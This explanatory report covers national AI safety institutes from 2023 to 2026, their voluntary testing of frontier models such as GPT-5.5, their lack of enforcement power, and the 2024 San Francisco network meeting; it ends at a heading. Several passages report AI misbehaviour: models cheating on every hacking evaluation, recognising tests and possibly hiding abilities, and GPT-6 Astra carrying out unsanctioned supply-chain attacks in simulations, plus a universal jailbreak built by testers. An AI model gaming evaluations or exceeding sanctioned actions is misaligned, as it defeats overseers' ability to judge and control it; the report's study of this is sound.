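# National AI safety institutes and the US turn from safety regulation to acceleration, 2023 to 2026

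## What an AI safety institute does and what it cannot do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to enforce anything. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Within a year, about ten governments had set one up, promised one, or named an existing office as one. Starting in January 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump revoked the main US order on AI safety, renamed the American institute and set out to speed up AI development in competition with China. In 2026 it brought back a voluntary form of the testing. How much the United States gave up in between depends on what the institutes could do, and their role was narrower than their name suggests.

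*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds three common features: technical staff working inside government, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Testing was central to the work of all three, though to different degrees. By autumn 2024 only the British institute had published substantial test results. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to rely on tests that its partners developed.

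The institutes test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The term has no fixed technical boundary. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises as more capable models are released. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the institutes have focused much of their testing on those areas.

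An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described four techniques. Automated question sets test a model's knowledge broadly but not deeply. In red-teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what a person can do with the model's help and with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations cover longer tasks in which the model plans and uses software on its own. On an early set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models that the institute examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. These scores show a steep rise in knowledge, but not whether a novice could do anything dangerous with the answers, which uplift studies are meant to test.

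Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer offers a model to customers or the public. No institute can test every model this way. The British institute chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to make the model available.

### One model, from access to release

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, as the American institute was then called) both examined GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, before OpenAI released it in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, gives an unusually full account of their work.

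OpenAI first gave each institute two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. One closely matched the version due for launch, and the other refused fewer requests. Testers need the more compliant copy because a model that refuses a hacking task can look less capable than it is. When the near-launch copy refused, CAISI's testers switched to the other one.

UK AISI then measured hacking ability in two ways. The first was a set of short expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 percentage points respectively, so the two results overlap, and UK AISI judged the model's overall lead on such tasks to be within the margin of error. The second, longer test was a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model had to complete a 32-step attack. UK AISI estimated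 that this would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 never completed them all, and the best model on record had done so in three of ten.

UK AISI interpreted this cautiously, saying that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone had got it inside, but that the simulation left out many of the defences that real networks have. GPT-5.5 also failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, no model had solved that scenario, and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary computing steps before reaching the industrial equipment. However, scores kept rising as testers let the model work for longer, up to the limits they had set, so the published figures are a lower bound on what it could do.

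CAISI's experts compared GPT-5.5 with a different earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and saw only a marginal increase in hacking ability. CAISI also worked with other parts of the US government to test whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained to help without refusing. The card gives no scores for the biology test.

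OpenAI did worse in the tests of its safeguards. The Decoder reported that UK AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's protections on many different requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked because of what The Decoder said was a configuration problem.

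An institute normally influences developers through exchanges like this one. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing before and after release, with developers using the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The company decides what to do next. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 under its own Preparedness Framework, a set of internal danger thresholds, and placed its hacking ability at "High" but below "Critical". It limited the riskiest kinds of hacking assistance to users in a vetted access programme, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released the model without UK AISI's confirmation that the last fixes worked. OpenAI did not need approval from either institute, and neither could have stopped the launch.

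A company can also decide to delay or restrict its own model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a later model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it planned to open the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first. No institute could have ordered these measures. But OpenAI had written the threshold, chosen the tests and judged the result itself. It also called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that most closely follows its developers' intentions. Later that month, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Publishing a finding like that is about the strongest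 step an institute can take when it disagrees with a developer.

### Testing without the power to compel

Most AI safety institutes cannot set rules, demand information or punish violations, as a regulator can. The British institute stated in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to certify any system as safe, and that it bore no responsibility for companies' release decisions. The European Union's AI Office does an institute's testing work but also has regulatory powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require documents from developers and run its own evaluations, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

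Araujo and colleagues argue that small expert bodies without regulatory powers can keep up with a fast-moving field partly because they don't need the procedures that must accompany coercive power, and that staying out of regulation also kept the institutes out of political fights. They add that government backing probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused voluntary testing risked stronger enforcement later. If that is right, an institute's bargaining position depends on companies believing that legislation is possible, and a government that promises not to regulate weakens its own institute's position.

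In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned an arrangement under which UK AISI could examine a model only with the developer's agreement, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. It also argued that evaluations were not sufficient on their own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that companies could withdraw their cooperation at any time, leaving UK AISI no recourse, and that by early 2026 British law still did not require evaluation.

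Defenders of voluntary testing argue that companies have their own interest in being tested. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the institutes with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because safety helps sell cars, and CSIS suggests that AI developers might also come to advertise their test results. The comparison omits the agency's power to set binding safety standards for cars and order recalls. Its star ratings supplement that legal minimum.

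Still, voluntary access has survived changes of government in both Britain and the United States. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they were working with the two countries' institutes on safeguards.

A legal duty to submit models would solve only part of the problem, because testers can misjudge what they see. Models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that in 22.1% of samples, the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a model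 can conceal its abilities from evaluators.

### NIST and the instruments of American law

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency founded in 1901. NIST maintains physical reference standards for measurement, develops test methods and writes technical guidance, including widely used guidance on cybersecurity. Companies follow this guidance by choice unless a law or contract requires them to. The institute was therefore surrounded by technical experts in an agency with no tradition of enforcement.

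An AI safety institute's powers and lifespan depend on its legal basis. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it immediately, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023. An order cannot appropriate money, and it can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing law gives the president that authority.

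A statute is harder to make and harder to undo. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and either the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto with two-thirds majorities. Removing it takes another statute or a court ruling. CSIS recounts that in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to authorise the US institute in law before the end of the year, arguing that this would give certainty to NIST's role in AI safety. Congress had not done so when the new administration took office.

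Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so when Congress legislates on a subject, it can forbid states to add their own rules. For example, where a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state generally may not impose a different one. Congress can also preempt state rules while putting little or nothing in their place, which leaves companies with fewer duties overall. A president normally cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, so an administration that wants to stop states from regulating AI needs Congress, or an agency acting under powers Congress has already granted.

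### Four measures of a retreat

A government can retreat from safety regulation by loosening binding duties on companies, reducing its access to models, publishing fewer results, or cutting funding and staff. It can do one of these without doing the others.

Binding duties are things a developer must do by law or face a penalty, such as reporting test results or disclosing accidents. Most institutes impose no such duties, so a government can rename or even close one without changing what developers are legally required to do. The federal government can also remove duties by preempting a state law, even if every institute continues its work unchanged.

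Testers' access to models varies. The testers of GPT-5.5 had a copy with reduced refusals, but a government that received only the public version a day before launch could also claim to have tested the model in advance. Judging an institute's access requires knowing how early its testers get a model, which versions they get, how long they have to test them, and whether all the leading developers take part.

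An institute can publish less while keeping its access to models, so that officials learn things that customers, researchers and legislators do not. Even the British institute, which publishes a great deal, keeps its detailed methods confidential and said in 2024 that it would release only a selection of results. Its publications include two joint pre-release evaluations with the American institute in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and a joint assessment in July 2026 of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The number of such reports is only a rough guide to how much the public learns, since a detailed evaluation contains far more information than a one-line finding in a company's own document.

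Money and staff limit all of this work. In 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, the US institute had $10 million and around a dozen people, while Britain had committed about £100 million to its own. Britain's AI Security Institute now reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A level budget can still mean less testing, because tests become harder to build as models improve. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes how its hacking evaluations have been made progressively harder since 2023. A larger budget also does not mean a wider remit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* traces how the British institute's mandate narrowed from broad AI safety to national security.

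## How governments founded the institutes, 2023 to autumn 2024

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023). It had £100 million, and its brief included finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. After it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, it built a research team inside government, and the leading AI companies promised it priority access to their models.

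The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the reasons for making the taskforce permanent. The companies that built the most advanced models ran most of the tests on them, and no outsider could verify the results. Tests related to national security also need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. Ministers expected the findings to inform later regulation, so they presented testing as a first step and left the question of binding rules open.

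The new institute kept only the taskforce's safety work, but its remit was still broad. It planned to test whether models could help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation, and whether they caused social harms such as discrimination and manipulation. It also planned to test how easily attackers could break the models' safeguards, and whether models might escape human control, for example by deceiving their overseers or copying themselves. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. CSIS put the budget at about £50 million a year.

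### Two agreements at Bletchley Park

Sunak launched the institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of a two-day summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 representatives attended, according to the chair's summary from the UK government. The summit produced two agreements with different signatories.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and assigns a particularly strong responsibility for safety to the companies that build them. The signatories resolved to support an international network of scientific research. They agreed to meet again in 2024 but created no new body and set no other deadline.

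A smaller group made the agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. Each government recognised that it had a growing role in ensuring external testing of frontier models developed in its own country, before and after release. The governments also planned to share results, when safe, with other countries where companies would offer the model.

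Some British officials described this promise more strongly than others. According to the chair's summary, the participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A minister was more cautious, reporting to the UK Parliament that companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted that the deal was not legally binding. Governments and companies therefore had to settle the details afterwards, including which models to test, how early and with what access.

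The institute's first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to have tests ready for the models that companies expected to release in 2024, including open-source ones. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI welcomed the institute. It also provided the secretariat for a scientific report on advanced AI, which the summit had commissioned and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired.

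### The 2023 order

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened, on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), goes well beyond safety testing to cover civil rights, workers, privacy, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Its main duties for developers of frontier models rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. It supplied the authority over private companies that an executive order lacks on its own.

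The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports, starting within 90 days, from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. The term covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and worked across many kinds of task. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at something that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. Adding safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

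Each company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs, who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected the training runs and parameters from attack. It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, this meant the results of any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reporting section did not require a company to get approval before releasing a model, so if officials learned of an alarming result before the release, they could object but had no power under this section to stop it.

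No one can be sure before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities, so the order used computing power as a provisional substitute. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, meaning linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below capacity, but the government would have learned from the reports who owned machines that could cross the training threshold within weeks or months.

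The usual estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

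6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38% of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Meta did not have to report the model on the basis of its training computation. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. CSIS notes that the EU's AI Act has special requirements for models above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that many, but in autumn 2024 the EU had not yet defined the requirements.

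In the same order, Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to tell the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. In September 2024, the department proposed detailed reporting requirements for both AI developers and cloud providers, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024).

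The order mostly required NIST to write guidance. NIST had 270 days to adapt its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software to generative AI, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write guidelines for red-teaming. It also had to help provide environments where developers could test their models. The Commerce Department released some of this work on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. NIST listed the US AI Safety Institute's first public draft guidance as part of the release.

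Some of that guidance, which NIST wrote for voluntary use, could have become compulsory. Under the order, the Department of Homeland Security had to build NIST's risk framework into its guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies. White House officials then had to coordinate steps to mandate suitable parts of those guidelines by regulation.

The department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the Bletchley summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would support the department's responsibilities under the order. It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks. Congress had not passed a statute to create it. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic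 adviser to Biden, became its head in February 2024. By that autumn, the department counted about 280 members in a consortium through which companies, universities and other groups took part in the institute's work.

### The institutes that followed

Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada and South Korea set up or announced similar bodies in the first half of 2024. Governments placed them in different kinds of organizations, including a technology ministry, a standards agency, a university and a public research institute.

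| Body | Start | Host | Money and staff as of 2024 | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About £50 million a year | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023, operating from early 2024 | NIST | $10 million; about a dozen people | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 people | None |
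| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from a research centre founded in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | None |
| EU AI Office | First half of 2024 | European Commission | About 50 people expected in its safety unit | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Announced April 2024, founded November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
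| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Announced May 2024, founded November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 people, both planned | None |

The staffing figures mix actual and planned numbers, and researchers counted differently. CSIS estimated that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each, about twice what Araujo and colleagues gave for the American one. The teams were small by either count, and most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year. CSIS also found that nearly all of them intended to do research, build and run tests, write guidelines, and promote those guidelines at home and abroad.

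### From bilateral deals to a planned network

The British and American governments signed the first detailed agreement between institutes on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, cooperate on research, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a public model. They would also share information, but only as far as national law and their contracts allowed. This limit mattered because both institutes depended on companies for confidential access, and a company could require secrecy in return. Later that month, as the Atlantic Council notes, the EU and the United States announced that the AI Office and the American institute would develop evaluation tools together.

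At a second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the Bletchley testing agreement agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which affirmed the importance of working together. The UK government described this as a commitment to launch an international network of publicly backed institutes, but CSIS points out that the statement set no specific goals and only suggested possible joint activities, such as sharing resources or developing tests.

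The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced that the American institute would help launch the Network and invite its members to the San Francisco area later that year. By September the initial membership now included Kenya but no longer included Germany or Italy. Australia, France and Kenya were founding members although none of them yet had an AI safety institute. The Network first met in November, after the US presidential election.

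In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and at what point those risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model, the UK government announced. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Twenty-seven countries also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Had they succeeded, outsiders would have had a common standard for judging the companies' choices.

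On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the American institute's separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the two sides would research how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement set no minimum testing period and did not specify which versions of a model the testers would receive. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. Kelly told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests, but NIST had announced signed agreements with only two.

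By then, supporters of the institutes were already arguing that safety work would help the industry grow. Kelly argued that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption and adoption drives innovation. CSIS compared safety testing to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. It noted that the summits were moving towards innovation and adoption, and advised the institutes to drop the "doom and gloom" and use this more popular message. So the political emphasis was shifting before Donald Trump returned to office, though the Biden administration still treated safety and growth as complementary.

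### Objections and replies

Critics complained most about the lack of legal force. Bengio welcomed the companies' Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. The British government answered that it needed evidence before it could regulate well. This was a reasonable position in 2023, when few officials could test a frontier model, but the government named no date or finding that would trigger legislation. In the United States, the reporting duty was binding but depended on an order that the next president could revoke. California's governor vetoed a state bill with firmer duties in September 2024.

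The institute's American supporters wanted Congress to establish it in law. It had support from both parties. In *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024), two Republican and two Democratic senators praised its first $10 million. Leading AI companies wrote to Congress in July 2024, before their better-known letter in October, to argue that a permanent institute would help industry and government develop voluntary standards and could help smaller firms that cannot run thorough tests of their own. The companies were thus lobbying to preserve the body that would test them, but a statute on those terms would have protected the institute from sudden closure without giving it any power over developers.

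Money was a more immediate problem. In the year Congress gave the institute $10 million, it cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes. Taylor (2024) reports in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but feared that new duties would distract it from its core research. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, warned that decaying buildings were endangering some staff.

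By the time of that hearing, the administration had asked for another $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work in its 2025 budget request. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped organise a letter in support, which more than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed in April 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had backed the letter, was still pressing for the money in January 2025. With so little funding, the American institute could examine a few important models but hardly the whole industry.

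The institutes also depended on the companies they tested. Britain's founding paper says that its institute's evaluations would depend on access to company systems, and that the institute would welcome staff on loan from industry. The UK AI Safety Institute reported in early 2024 that pre-release testing had begun, but in April Politico reported that many companies had still not shared their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. His explanation had some merit, since the two governments had signed their agreement on shared methods only that month. But the Bletchley testing agreement was by then almost six months old.

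In a report that Microsoft funded, CSIS replied that government testers, unlike a company's own safety team, at least had no financial stake in the results. This answers the worry about biased findings better than the worry about access, because a tester with no commercial interest can still see only what the developer chooses to show.

China's absence from the planned Network drew comment because its government had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Silicon UK called the country "notable by its absence". The governments had given their reasons earlier. In the Bletchley testing agreement, they spoke of working with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and in May 2024 Raimondo wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". A small group of allies could also share sensitive findings more easily. CSIS saw a case for opening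 the Network to more countries because AI risks cross borders, but warned that a larger membership might slow it down.

As a result, no member government could count on seeing a Chinese company's model before release. One Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, had signed commitments in Seoul, but they gave outsiders no right to test its models.

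## The San Francisco meeting of November 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The US departments of Commerce and State, which had announced the dates in September, hosted the meeting at the Golden Gate Club in San Francisco's Presidio. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

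The hosts planned a working meeting for technical staff, according to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch. It covered three subjects: the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. The hosts also invited companies, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network. Hundreds of people attended, according to GovTech's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*, a San Francisco Chronicle report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most prominent technology executive to speak, according to Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024), and IBM, Apple and Salesforce sent representatives.

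### Raimondo on speed and safety

In her keynote address, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that advancing AI was right but that doing it "as quickly as possible, just because we can" was not smart, TIME reported. She asked why anyone would choose to let AI cause widespread unemployment, compromise global security or even wipe out humanity. Some people feared that safety work would slow the industry down, and she answered them with the same argument as Elizabeth Kelly, the head of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), that safety wins the trust on which adoption depends (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*).

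That argument works best for failures that customers notice, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, because those lose the developer sales. A model that helps someone plan a bioterrorist attack mostly harms people who never bought it, and its customers may be satisfied until the attack happens.

Raimondo also promised more than her institute could deliver when she argued that developers should not release a system they cannot certify as safe. She stressed in the same speech that the institute was "not a regulator". In a technical report published the day before, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had warned readers not to treat their test results as an indication that any model was safe or appropriate for release. Neither institute offered the kind of certificate her rule seemed to require.

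Amodei told the meeting that testing had to become mandatory, although governments would need to be careful about how they did it. He also argued that safety research often improves the product, citing work on explaining models' behaviour that had made the models more effective. Hong Yuen Poon, a deputy secretary in Singapore's digital ministry, worried about the "missed use" of AI as well as its misuse. Axios described this fear of being left behind as common among developing countries.

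### The Network's documents and the American taskforce

All ten members agreed to a mission statement dated 21 November (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It built on the statement of intent that all of them except Kenya had made in Seoul. The members planned to advance research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, find shared ways of interpreting the results, and help countries in every region take part by giving them information and technical tools. Each of the four plans is qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the statement has no deadlines or budget. Members could choose, for instance, whether to share the results of their national tests.

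The EU AI Office and the British government coordinated a second text, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members set out six qualities of a good assessment:

- Actionable: the results can lead directly to proportionate safeguards.
- Transparent: the assessors disclose methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
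- Comprehensive: the assessment covers many kinds of harm, including the effects of wide adoption.
- Multistakeholder: specialists from several fields contribute, and so do people whom the system may affect.
- Iterative: the assessors repeat the work before and after release.
- Reproducible: independent evaluators can check it.

To make assessments actionable, the members suggested comparing the estimated risk with a tolerance level set in advance. They proposed no levels, and each member remained free to weigh risks against benefits in its own way, so two governments could follow all six points and still disagree about whether a model was acceptable. Secrecy also limited the other principles. The British institute withheld its findings on biology from the test report that it and the American institute published that week.

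The members also agreed on a research agenda for synthetic content. It covered how well existing techniques for showing the origin of an image or recording withstand tampering, whether better techniques were possible, and how to stop models from producing material such as child sexual abuse images. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for the work.

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
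| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | A$2.2 million (about $1.4 million) a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges total about $11.3 million counting one year of each annual pledge, and $16.7 million counting all four years of South Korea's. The United States made the largest pledge for a single year, but that money was for building up safe and responsible AI in countries that received US aid, and research on synthetic content was only one part of that work.

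Alongside the Network's announcements, the American institute launched a US government taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the agencies were to develop tests and run joint red-teaming exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks. This gave the institute's staff of a dozen or two the help of specialists and laboratories it could not have paid for itself.

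NIST presented the taskforce as a way to maintain American leadership and stop adversaries from misusing American technology, goals that a Republican administration could accept as easily as a Democratic one. The taskforce continued after the change of president, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies.

### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint test in October and November 2024, with input from the other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters Meta had published, so they did not have to negotiate access. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams aimed to learn how to test together and did not expect new findings about safety. They met weekly, documented their choices, and used two software platforms,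 Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

The teams picked three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests academic knowledge in fourteen languages. The members acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models, and none of the three measures a dangerous ability.

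On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the Singaporeans measured an accuracy of 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could produce. A correct solution counts as wrong if the software misses the final answer or if the model reaches its text limit before writing it. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was 94.8%.

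On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, refined for this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The F1 score combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced:

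F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "1066" and the model writes "in 1066", then P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 2/3, even though the model has understood the passage. A prompt that gets the model to answer in the expected form can therefore raise the score without improving its comprehension.

The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times the margin of error published for either. Those margins do not account for differences in prompts. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80 points, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two. Unlike the problem with the maths scores, this difference did not come from a mistake that the teams could correct. They suggested reporting the range of results from several prompting strategies instead of a single score, and discussed registering methods before a test begins. For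 dangerous abilities, the highest score is usually the most useful, since a determined attacker would also try to improve the prompt.

Only the American team ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with relatively little digital text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team used worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The members thought native speakers could help make such tests fairer, which was a practical argument for including countries like Kenya in the Network. A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), lists nine of the ten founding members as participants, all except the United States.

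### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

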